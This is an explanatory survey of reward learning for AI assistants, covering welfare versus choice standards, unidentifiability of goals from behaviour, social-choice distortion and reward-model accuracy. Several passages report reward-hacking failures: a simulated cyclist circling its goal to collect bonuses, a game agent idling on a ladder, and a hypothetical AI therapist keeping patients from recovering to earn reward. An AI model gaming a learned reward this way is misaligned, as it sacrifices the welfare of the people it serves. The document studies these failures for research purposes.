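Training on welfare is less open to the charge of paternalism when it corrects a mistake than when it overrules a wish. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants the chocolate and would enjoy it, so the parent is overruling a wish. By contrast, someone on the more expensive of two otherwise identical energy tariffs has made a mistake by their own standards. An owner who picks A because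 they believe the market is large is more like the energy customer.

How the assistant influences the owner also matters. Hausman and Welch, whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden discuss, define autonomy as people's control over their own evaluations and choices. They contrast rational persuasion, which respects that control, with exploiting flaws in people's decision-making to push them towards an option. Reply B is rational persuasion because it gives reasons about costs and customers that the owner can reject. A reply that made registering a company sound tedious, so that the owner lost interest, might protect the same savings, but it would do so by exploiting a flaw in the owner's decision-making. A reward model that counted only the savings would score the two replies equally.

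Measuring someone's welfare is also different from having the authority to promote it. A doctor can know that a patient would be better off without cigarettes and still have no right to take them away. Similarly, a reward model could measure benefit correctly while users kept control over whether an assistant acted on it. RLHF makes this separation harder to keep because it trains the assistant on the reward model's scores before anyone uses it.

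Anderson and colleagues try to preserve it by proposing that companies offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, and users could overrule it or change modes. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and screen design can still steer people, and want companies to have these audited.

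The proposal depends on choices more than its aim suggests. Suppose that on Monday the owner turns the coach on, and on Friday, tired and anxious, turns it off to hear some praise. The company must either let the switch work, and so follow Friday's choice, or explain why Monday's choice deserved more respect.

### A rational agent inside the person

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden charge that economists imagine a rational agent inside each person. This is a particular problem for informed preference, because working out what someone would have chosen without errors assumes that there is an answer to find. In one experiment, students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it does not show which figure is the mistake.

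To test the assumption, they imagine a man named Joe who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and a SuperReasoner who has Joe's tastes but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much nicer the cake would taste. If those facts don't settle which is better for him overall, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So even with perfect reasoning, his choice may depend on the display as much as Joe's does. Economists who expect perfect reasoning to produce one stable ranking must be assuming that the inner agent has preferences that reasoning alone doesn't supply.

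Hausman replied that he needs no such agent. Suppose someone cares about her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets them each time. We can say she would prefer fruit if she were fully rational, because that preference fits her other attitudes, without supposing that some inner self has already formed it. In their answer, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

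Fit with a person's other attitudes is a better foundation than a hidden agent, but it may not produce a single answer. The woman's attitudes would also become consistent if she stopped caring so much about her health.

The criticism therefore applies to some parts of the business-plan comparison more than others. Whether the market is too small doesn't depend on how anyone frames the question, so an owner who picks A because they are wrong about it has made an identifiable mistake. But the owner may have no informed preference about whether the bad news should come before or after the compliments, as with the cake and the fruit. If so, a reward model's prediction of that preference would reflect whatever its designers had assumed.

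### Measuring what happens to people

Many economists rejected experienced utility because they thought feelings were private and could not be measured. Kahneman and colleagues reply that loudness and warmth are private too, and that psychologists measure them successfully because different people's reports rise with physical intensity in similar ways. In the colonoscopy research, one group of patients gave no ratings during the procedure, and an observer estimated their discomfort each minute instead. The average of the observer's peak and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that measuring experience is technically difficult but not hopeless.

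Pain during a medical procedure is an easier case than life as a whole, because everyone knows what caused the pain. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) describes how people misjudge their future feelings because they underestimate how far they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. This makes forecasts of happiness a poor substitute for measuring it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add that what people are thinking about also distorts their judgements of present happiness. Kahneman and Sugden consider the day reconstruction method, in which people recall the previous day episode by episode and report how each one felt.

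Even with a perfect questionnaire, a developer would need many participants to compare the effects of two replies on welfare. Suppose B raises life satisfaction a year later by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small but worthwhile effect for a single reply. A trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of significance, and it would take a year to compare one pair of replies. Developers fit reward models to very large numbers of comparisons, so they could measure welfare directly for only a tiny fraction and would have to generalise from those.

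Denton and colleagues add that diary studies and panels that follow people over time are hard to scale up, and that it is difficult to trace an outcome to a model's behaviour when so much else happens in a person's life. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys are noisy and raise privacy concerns, and recommend collecting only a little data, and only from people who have agreed to it. They answer the claim that welfare is too hard to measure by arguing that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which may affect people's lives just as much and which nobody checks. That is a good reason to start measuring welfare, but it doesn't show that the measurements will be good enough to train on.

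### Norms for an assistant's role

The AI researchers who have taken up these arguments disagree about what should replace preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are not basic because people construct them from reasons and values. A record of which option someone ranked higher leaves out those reasons. In the business-plan example, the 80 people who picked A may have done so because it was warm, because it was short or because they believed it. Their reasons affect how a new reply that is both warm and honest about the costs would do. It should do well against A if people picked A for its warmth, but it may do no better than B did if they picked A because they believed it.

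Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate values such as honesty and kindness, weighs those values against each other as far as they can, and then decides. A program that modelled these stages could learn that someone wanted kindness and honesty, while an ordinary reward model would learn only which option they wanted.

They still don't adopt the welfare standard. They see informed preference as a partial solution, because people's values also change for reasons other than learning facts. They propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its role. For a general assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits it is unsure what the person wants and helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It also respects other people and the person's deeper values, which can take priority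 over an immediate request. Society would have to agree on the details.

RLHF arguably already relies on norms to some extent, since annotators who follow guidelines on helpfulness or truthfulness are judging how well a reply meets a norm. If so, a reward model is correct when it predicts sound judgements about what a good assistant would do, a standard that differs from both the choice standard and the welfare standard.

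It may not be separate from welfare, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that judging whether an action is helpful means working out a person's goals and then whether the action furthered them. Suppose an annotator marks reply A as more helpful, and the owner, who wanted the business to survive, loses everything because of that reply. The annotator was wrong about helpfulness because they looked at the reply instead of the outcome. Unlike welfare, though, role norms explain why an assistant shouldn't lie to an owner even when a lie would protect the savings.

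### Models trained for long-term well-being

Two position papers from 2026 go further towards the welfare standard. Denton and colleagues group the long-term effects of using AI under thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. They take a warning from recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. Platforms found that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests and turned to longer-term measures, but these mostly tracked whether users kept coming back. By that test, an owner who came back every day for a year to be praised would count as a success.

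Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, each harder to obtain than the last. The first is features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it keeps sympathy separate from endorsement. In the business-plan example, such a signal would reward a reply that acknowledged the owner's hard work without calling the plan sound. The second comes from a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third comes from comparing whole conversations by their results and preferring those that end in less regret or greater clarity. The easier signals would still have to be checked against real outcomes, so they reduce the need for long-term measurement but don't remove it.

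One example is a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Over several weeks, the same reply can keep the user from facing the situation, and comparing single replies would not penalise it. If that is right, a reward model that scores one reply at a time could be wrong about welfare even when each score looks sensible.

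Both papers are proposals, and neither reports training a model this way. Both also concede that there is no agreed standard of well-being. Anderson and colleagues say they don't require anyone to commit to one philosophical doctrine. Denton and colleagues describe standards of well-being as "pluralistic and culturally situated", and reject replacing immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of long-term welfare. They ask developers to state whose welfare a system serves, over what period and according to which values.

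Staying neutral is hard once training starts, because somebody has to choose a measure. Anderson and colleagues suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives as a whole, and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several components of flourishing. They also mention regret and progress towards goals. An owner who keeps the family shop open at a loss because of a promise to a dying parent might score well on a measure of meaning and relationships but badly on any measure that includes savings. Hersch's objection therefore also applies to the practical decision about what to reward.

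A developer could still use the cases on which the theories agree. If A would make the owner miserable, cost them their savings and lead them to do something they would have rejected had they known the facts, then all three families of theory favour B, and the developer can train on that pair without choosing among them. The developer would have to leave the family shop case out of the training data, or give it a label that openly reflects somebody's view of what a good life contains.

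## What mathematics shows about inferring benefit from choices

A developer who adopts the welfare standard usually has many records of choices and few measurements of benefit, so they have to infer benefit from choices. Mathematicians and computer scientists have shown that a developer can infer a lot this way with the right assumptions, but can't get those assumptions from the choices themselves.

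### Differences that change no decision

Many different reward functions lead to the same decisions. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the decisions. The constant can differ between requests, such as ten points for one and three for another, because a user only chooses among replies to the same request. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also keeps the replies in order.

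Whether rescaling the scores is harmless depends on how they are used. Best-of-N sampling uses only their order, so doubling every score doesn't change which response it picks. In the Bradley–Terry model, though, doubling a score gap of ln 4 in A's favor raises the predicted share of users who choose A from 80% to 94%. In RLHF, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

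Another harmless change, called potential shaping, matters when events unfold over several steps. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If a rough draft of a business plan has a potential of 2 and a fully costed plan has 5, costing the draft earns a bonus of about 3, and discarding the costings loses about 3. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(final situation) − Φ(starting situation). The first term shrinks toward zero as T grows, and the second doesn't depend on what the person does, so the ranking of long-run strategies doesn't change.

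Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this method in 1999. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a case in which other researchers gave bonuses for progress without taking them back. Their simulated cyclist earned reward for moving closer to its goal, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal and collect a bonus on every approach.

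Two reward functions can therefore look very different and still be the same for practical purposes. Distance measures such as EPIC and STARC account for this by putting both functions into a standard form that removes shifts, scaling and shaping, then measuring the remaining difference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) cites such distances as one way to judge an inferred reward, along with the looser test of whether the same action is best under the inferred and true rewards. Both require knowing the true reward. Researchers know it in a simulation because they wrote it, but nobody has a complete reward function for a real person's welfare.

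### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a much more serious ambiguity. People make mistakes, so what they do depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that does the turning a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns behaviour, with all the person's biases and errors built in. If π is the behaviour that somebody observes, then a planner and a reward function explain it whenever

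p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that watching for longer can't help.

Suppose a user picks the flattering reply from every pair. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" explanations that would fit this user perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant should do if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks flattery whatever the reward is | 0 for every reply | Anything, since all replies are equally good |
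| Greedy: picks the reply with the highest reward | 1 for flattery, 0 for other replies | Flatter the user |
| Anti-greedy: picks the reply with the lowest reward | −1 for flattery, 0 for other replies | Never flatter the user |

The greedy planner picks flattery because its reward of 1 is higher than 0. The anti-greedy planner also picks flattery, because −1 is lower than 0. The indifferent planner doesn't compare rewards. All three predict every pick correctly, but they imply completely different things about what is good for the user.

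Most people would prefer another explanation, that the user wants a business that survives, enjoys praise a little, and mistakes confident praise for evidence. That fits too, but so does the opposite explanation, that the user wants the business to fail but plans as if they wanted it to survive. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p with the reward −R behaves exactly as p does with R.

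The general theorem has a short proof. For any behaviour, there is an indifferent planner that produces it whatever the reward function. Every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with this planner, so behaviour alone can't rule out any of them.

The competing explanations predict the same choices, including those the user would make with more information or time, so none of this is a problem for the choice standard. A problem arises only when a developer wants to know which of those choices are good for the user.

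### How much an assistant could lose

An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation optimises the wrong reward and loses some of the true reward. This loss is the most reward it could have earned minus what it did earn, both measured by the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

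The case of two replies shows why. Let rewards run from −1 to 1, and let the assistant give reply A with probability q. If A is worth 1 and B is worth −1, the assistant loses 2 points each time it gives B, so its expected loss is 2(1 − q). If the values are reversed, its expected loss is 2q. The larger of these is never below 1, so the assistant can't guarantee a better result than it gets by tossing a coin, which has an expected loss of exactly 1 in both cases. The worst possible loss is 2.

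This is a worst case over every conceivable goal, including absurd ones. A developer would worry less if there were a neutral way to exclude the absurd goals.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. To make the rule precise, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. They show that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest.

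Suppose the shortest program for the user's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour must together take at least about 10,000 bits, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. The degenerate explanations might take only 50 bits more, because each consists of the program for the behaviour plus a short wrapper, such as "ignore the reward" or "give 1 point for whatever this program would do".

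A realistic explanation also has to specify how strongly praise sways the user, on which subjects, and how far each pick departs from what the user wants. Suppose this takes 2,000 bits more than describing the behaviour alone. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a degenerate explanation is 2^1,950 times as probable as the realistic one at the start. Simplicity also barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite, because the mirror image of the realistic explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

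Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are simple and that mirror images are about equally complex. Nobody has a formal definition of "realistic", so they can only argue informally that the realistic explanation is more complex. In one well-known experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to contain many such details. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that takes a side in these disagreements contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

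The length of a program depends on its language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the realistic explanation and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the inventor already knew it. The proof covers languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, take little code. Ordinary programming languages easily meet this condition, though nobody has settled which languages are reasonable in general.

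Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. The degenerate explanations remain if we count running time as well as length, or if we limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, because the greedy planner is about the simplest possible planner and zero is the simplest possible reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but someone could build new degenerate explanations by using the indifferent planner for some requests and the greedy one for the rest.

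### What a normative assumption adds

People do work out what other people want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

For instance, a developer might assume that a user who has read the cost table and can explain it picks the reply that serves them better. If that user picks B, the developer can conclude that B has the higher reward and treat quick picks of A as the planner's mistakes. This rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. But the picks can't justify the assumption, because they would look the same if studying the table made the user needlessly timid. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for excluding choices has the same structure.

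Reading the scores from ordinary RLHF as measures of benefit also requires a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry model then serves as the planner, which implies that people pick the better reply more often than not.

Knowing how a person reasons can help show what they want, but the reasoning also has to be interpreted. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, and Bob is betting as if he has a stronger one. Alice calls, so they compare cards. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be in love with Bob, believe he has the better hand, and want him to win. Those goals are opposites in this hand. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning like computer code might find a variable called "chance of winning" that depends on her cards, which would suggest she wants the money. But that inference works only if the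 variable means what its name suggests, and the variables in a real brain don't come with names.

Planners can also describe manipulation. Suppose a year of flattery has led a user to pick flattery more often. The user may be rational and now value flattery, or their goals may be unchanged and the assistant has made them worse at pursuing those goals. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's goals as putting them in situations where their behaviour serves their own reward badly, which matches the second explanation. They admit that the definition is too broad, because it would include an assistant that merely failed to make the user perfectly rational. It also leaves out self-determination, so an assistant could score well by taking decisions away from people who make mistakes.

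### Mistakes about what a reply contains

With a more specific assumption about people's mistakes, a developer can recover a goal even from badly misinformed choices. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand. The hand sometimes stopped in front of a ball without grasping it, and some people approved because, from the camera's angle, they thought it had succeeded. If the developers had known what these people believed, they could have interpreted the approval as approval of grasping the ball.

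Lang and Forré represent a reply or an action by its features and assume that a person's judgement adds up how much they like each feature, weighted by how much of it they believe is there. Suppose the owner of the weak business plan cares about warmth and soundness, and write w and s for the value of one unit of each. The owner thinks flattering reply A has one unit of warmth and one of soundness, and gives it 3 points. The owner thinks critical reply B has no warmth and only half a unit of soundness, and gives it 1 point. So

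w + s = 3 and 0.5s = 1

which gives s = 2 and w = 1. In fact A has one unit of warmth and no soundness, and B has no warmth and a full unit of soundness. By the owner's own values A is worth 1 point and B is worth 2, although the owner rated A three times as high.

The method fails if the owner's beliefs don't vary enough. If the owner had thought that B contained half a unit of each feature and given it 1.5 points, both ratings would have implied only that w + s = 3. Soundness could then be worth 2 and warmth 1, which favours B, or soundness 1 and warmth 2, which favours A. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features people believe they see vary enough to cover the combinations that can actually occur.

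A developer also has to know what the owner believes, and for real people there is no ready list of features to work from. Lang and Forré show that a rougher belief model is enough if it can represent every set of values and judgements that the true one allows and also passes the test of variety. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI systems, but this is a preliminary proposal that they haven't tried. For the business plan, a short quiz about the cost table might be a more practical start.

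### Mistakes about what happens next

The owner may understand both replies perfectly and still be wrong about where they lead. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study choices between short stretches of events, such as a few moves in a game. They assume that people score a stretch by what happens during it plus what they expect afterwards:

score = sum of rewards during the stretch + V(situation at the end)

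V is the person's own forecast of future reward, which may be badly wrong.

Suppose the owner gives a surviving business 10 points, a failed one −10, and hearing criticism −1. After reply A, which contains no criticism, the owner would open immediately and expects a 90% chance of survival, so A scores 0 + (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 8. After reply B, which criticizes the plan, the owner would rework it first and expects to lose the premises as a result, cutting the chance of survival to 70%. B therefore scores −1 + (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 3, and the owner picks A.

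Of the 5-point gap, 1 point comes from the sting and 4 come from the forecasts. A standard reward model is based on the assumption that people judge only the replies they are shown, so it would count all 5 points as the owner's preference for praise over criticism.

Marklund and Van Roy fit the rewards and the forecasts separately. Comparisons between stretches that end in the same situation are especially useful, because the forecasts cancel, leaving only the rewards. If the data also include stretches in which businesses survive or fail, a developer can learn what the owner wants and then put in better forecasts. Suppose the true chance of survival is 10% after A and 60% after B. Then A is worth −8 and B is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the developer can conclude from choices that favoured A that B serves the owner better.

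An earlier model, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available action, doesn't allow this correction. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure at the right-hand end of a grid. A person who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, will prefer moves to the left. If the learning program is built on the correct layout and on the assumption that the person knows that layout, it will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

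Marklund and Van Roy prove that their method recovers the right goal under two conditions, even if the person's forecasts are wrong. Some reward function must represent what the person wants over the long run, and the person must judge each stretch of events by imagining what would follow it, using one consistent picture of the world. In a small simulation, two people shared a goal, but one of them believed that a robot could walk through walls. The method recovered the goal from either person's choices.

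The proof also requires the person to believe that a stretch of events affects the future only temporarily. An owner who thinks bankruptcy would ruin the rest of their life doesn't meet that condition, and irreversible harm is where a developer would most want to get welfare right.

Both methods correct people's beliefs but not their desires. At best they recover informed preferences, so if an owner knowingly wants praise, the inferred reward for praise will still be high.

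### Treating means as ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a chess player who protects the queen only because it helps to win. A reward model that assumed each choice was made for its own sake would assign value to keeping the queen, apart from its use in winning.

Marklund and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong, though it might seem harmless or even useful because an assistant that values the steps towards a goal should move towards it. Their abstract example has only three situations, and could describe a trader who runs pop-up shops. The trader earns 0 a week while waiting for premises. Each week of waiting has a small chance of producing an offer, after which the trader has to prepare, at a cost of 1 a week. After at least one week of preparing, the trader can open for a week, which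 is worth 20, and then the waiting starts again.

If the chance of an offer is 1 in 100, a full cycle lasts 102 weeks on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 a week. Preparing forever would earn −1 a week, the worst possible result. Suppose a reward model gives preparing a score of 1 because good things usually follow it, and scores everything else correctly. Under these scores, a full cycle earns 21 points in 102 weeks, or about 0.21 a week, while preparing forever earns 1 a week. An assistant trained on this model will keep the trader preparing forever, so the shop will never open.

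Very little confusion is enough. Marklund and colleagues write the mistaken reward as a mixture:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where value measures how good the prospects are from each situation. With the numbers for the pop-up shop, a β of just over 6% is enough to make preparing forever look best. They prove that for any fixed amount of confusion, however slight, the worst result follows once the final reward is large enough and the chance of an offer small enough.

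Standard reward learning can completely confuse people's forecasts with rewards. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same starting situation, and choose partly by what they expect to happen next, as in Marklund and Van Roy's model. The reward from the starting situation is the same for both steps and cancels out, so only their forecasts for the two new situations affect the choice. A program built on the assumption that people judge only immediate reward will therefore learn the forecasts as if they were rewards. Comparing two replies to the same request has much the same structure.

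A similar failure happened in practice when an AI system, trained with a learned reward to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on transcripts might score each short success highly. A cured patient would stop producing these successes, so the system could get the most reward by keeping the patient at one minute.

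According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a step towards it is easy to repeat but unpleasant or costly. Their proof covers only the three-situation example, and they expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real reward models. Potential shaping would avoid the problem in the pop-up shop, because preparing would earn its bonus only once, not every week. But the developer would have to know which part of the learned reward was a bonus for progress, and standard comparisons don't show that.

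### What consistent choices hide

Even when a person makes no mistakes, their choices can fail to show a developer how much each option is worth to them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a system that watches a person still learning what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If the viewer gradually settles on the best option, the system can do nearly as well by recommending whatever the viewer chose last. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. A viewer who always watches thrillers might like them only slightly better than comedies, or might hate comedies.

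Inconsistency helps here, because if the viewer keeps choosing noisily, with better films more likely but not certain to be picked, we can infer how much they like each genre from how often they choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a simple method based on these frequencies works if the viewer's estimates become accurate over time. Knowing how much one person likes each genre may not matter much, since the best recommendation is the same either way, but it matters a great deal when one assistant serves people who disagree.

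### Adding people up

Suppose 100 people compare A and B. For 51 of them, A is better by 1 point. For the other 49, B is better by 10 points. Nobody makes a mistake, and everyone always picks the reply that is better for them, so A wins by 51 to 49. But the average benefit of A over B is

(51 × 1 − 49 × 10) / 100 = −4.39

so choosing A for everyone makes people worse off on average. Now suppose that the 51 people prefer A by 10 points and the 49 prefer B by 1. A still wins by 51 to 49, and its average advantage is now +4.61. The two populations produce identical comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same gap for both, ln(51/49), or 0.04. Asking everyone the same question a thousand times would change nothing.

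The developer in this example knows exactly how people choose, so the difficulty is separate from the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. Multiplying one person's rewards by ten changes none of that person's decisions, but it changes the average across people. To calculate the average, a developer has to assume that a point means the same amount of benefit for everyone, and can't confirm this from people's choices.

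Noise in people's choices reveals a little about how strong their preferences are. If each person followed the Bradley–Terry model, those with a 1-point preference would pick the reply that benefits them less 27% of the time, while those with a 10-point preference would almost never do so. A would then win about 37% of comparisons in the first population and 64% in the second, so the reply that won most comparisons would be the better one on average in both. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out, so strong and very strong preferences produce nearly the same choices. If 60 people prefer A by 5 points and 40 prefer B by 10, A wins about 60% of the time even though B is better on average by 1 point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ambiguity arises for any rule that turns preferences into choice probabilities, unless the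 rule is linear.

### Which reply wins

With more than two replies, the result also depends on how a method combines the votes. Halpern and colleagues describe a finding, rediscovered several times since the 1920s, that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks replies by their average chance of beating another reply drawn from the same pool. This holds with unlimited data and a separate score for each reply. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, ranks candidates in much the same way.

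Suppose we add reply C, the refusal to give business advice, and the 51 people rank the replies A, B, C while the 49 rank them B, C, A. A wins 51% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins 49% against A but 100% against C, an average of 74.5%, so the reward model now puts B first. That is right if the 49 people have the strong preferences and wrong if the 51 do. Adding a useless third reply has reversed the ranking of A and B without giving the model any information about how much anyone benefits. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies can also distort the ranking, because several paraphrases of one reply count as several rivals.

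Pooling people's choices can also produce circular preferences, which no set of scores can fit, even when each person is consistent. If one person ranks the replies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a more detailed reward model can expose more of these cycles because it distinguishes replies that a cruder model treats as identical. The cruder model, however, misses real differences between those replies. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit.

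### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average benefit these methods can lose. They use a measure from the theory of voting called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

taken over the population for which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 4 means that some population gets only a quarter of what it could have had.

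Utilities here run from 0 to 1. On that scale, suppose the 51 people in the first population get 0.1 from A and nothing from B, and the other 49 get 1 from B and nothing from A. Choosing A gives an average utility of 0.051, and choosing B gives 0.49.

Choosing A, as the majority prefers, therefore achieves about 10% of the best possible average, a distortion of 9.6. If the 51 people got only 0.001 from A, the comparisons would be the same but the distortion would be about 960. When people always pick their favourite, the distortion has no upper limit without further restrictions on their utilities. Even with the usual restrictions, the unavoidable distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options.

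Gölz and colleagues get better guarantees by assuming that each person chooses noisily, following the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities multiplied by β. As before, a larger β means more consistent choices (this β is unrelated to the one for confusing means with ends). They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

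even with unlimited people. That is 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5, and about 5 when β is 10. So with β at 5, any method will leave some population with no more than about 40% of the average benefit it could have had. The loss is smallest when people choose almost at random, because the curve is nearly straight there, although a developer would then need far more data.

They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the scores and looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes. For large β the results are:

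| Method | Free to move any distance from the starting model | Limited in how far it can move |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, or has no limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The limit on movement represents the penalty that developers use in RLHF. With such a limit, the order of the scores and the sizes of the gaps between them both matter, and pooled scores are a poor measure of those sizes. RLHF's distortion can be unbounded when the developer doesn't draw the two replies in a pair independently.

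Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't always choose the better reply. In the example with replies A, B and C, it would choose A, which beats each of the others by 51 to 49, while RLHF would choose B. A is the better choice for one of the two populations, and B is better for the other.

These bounds describe the worst-case population, and an ordinary one may lose much less. They also apply to one request at a time and assume that the system can produce any mix of replies. Most importantly for the welfare standard, they assume that each person's choices follow their own utility apart from random noise. Flattery that misleads nearly everyone in the same direction would cause a further loss that distortion doesn't measure.

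Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, though only under particular assumptions about how those preferences relate to features of the replies. Instead of maximizing the average, a developer could then favor a reply that benefits everyone moderately over one that benefits half of them a lot. The time people take to choose is also some evidence of how strongly they feel, although a user may hesitate over the business plan because the cost table is hard to read.

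## How well reward models predict choices, and how stable those choices are

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy. They take comparisons held back from training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the reply that a person picked. Random guessing gets 50% on average. A result of 70% can come from a poor reward model or a nearly perfect one, depending on how much people agree with each other.

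### The ceiling on accuracy

As in the business-plan example, if people split 80–20 on every pair and each label records one person's pick, no fixed prediction can be right more than 80% of the time. This ceiling on accuracy is the average size of the majority across pairs, so if half the pairs split 80–20 and the other half 60–40, it is 70%. Asking more people about each pair and using the majority's pick as the label raises the ceiling. With three people per pair, it is about 90% on 80–20 pairs. A reward model given information about each user could also beat 80%, by predicting which users will pick the less popular option.

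Most collections have only one label per pair, so developers have to estimate the ceiling. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. Suppose the researchers and annotators were random members of one population. If the same share p of people picks the more popular reply in every pair, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 63% when p, and therefore the ceiling, is about 75%. But if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 63%. The true ceiling would lie between 63% and about 75%.

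Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores. In the business-plan example, a gap of 0.01 in favour of reply A gives the same 80% accuracy as the correctly fitted gap of 1.39.

### Results on human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena in a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Excluding ties, the best reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes. General-purpose language models asked to judge the replies did about as well. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the votes, and a combination of several judges agreed with 68.6%.

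More recent figures are higher for at least one reward model. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked two reward models against votes from the same site, again without ties. The company that runs the site had trained one on more than five million human comparisons, and the other was a public model from the Skywork series.

| Type of request | Arena's own reward model | Public Skywork model |
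|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
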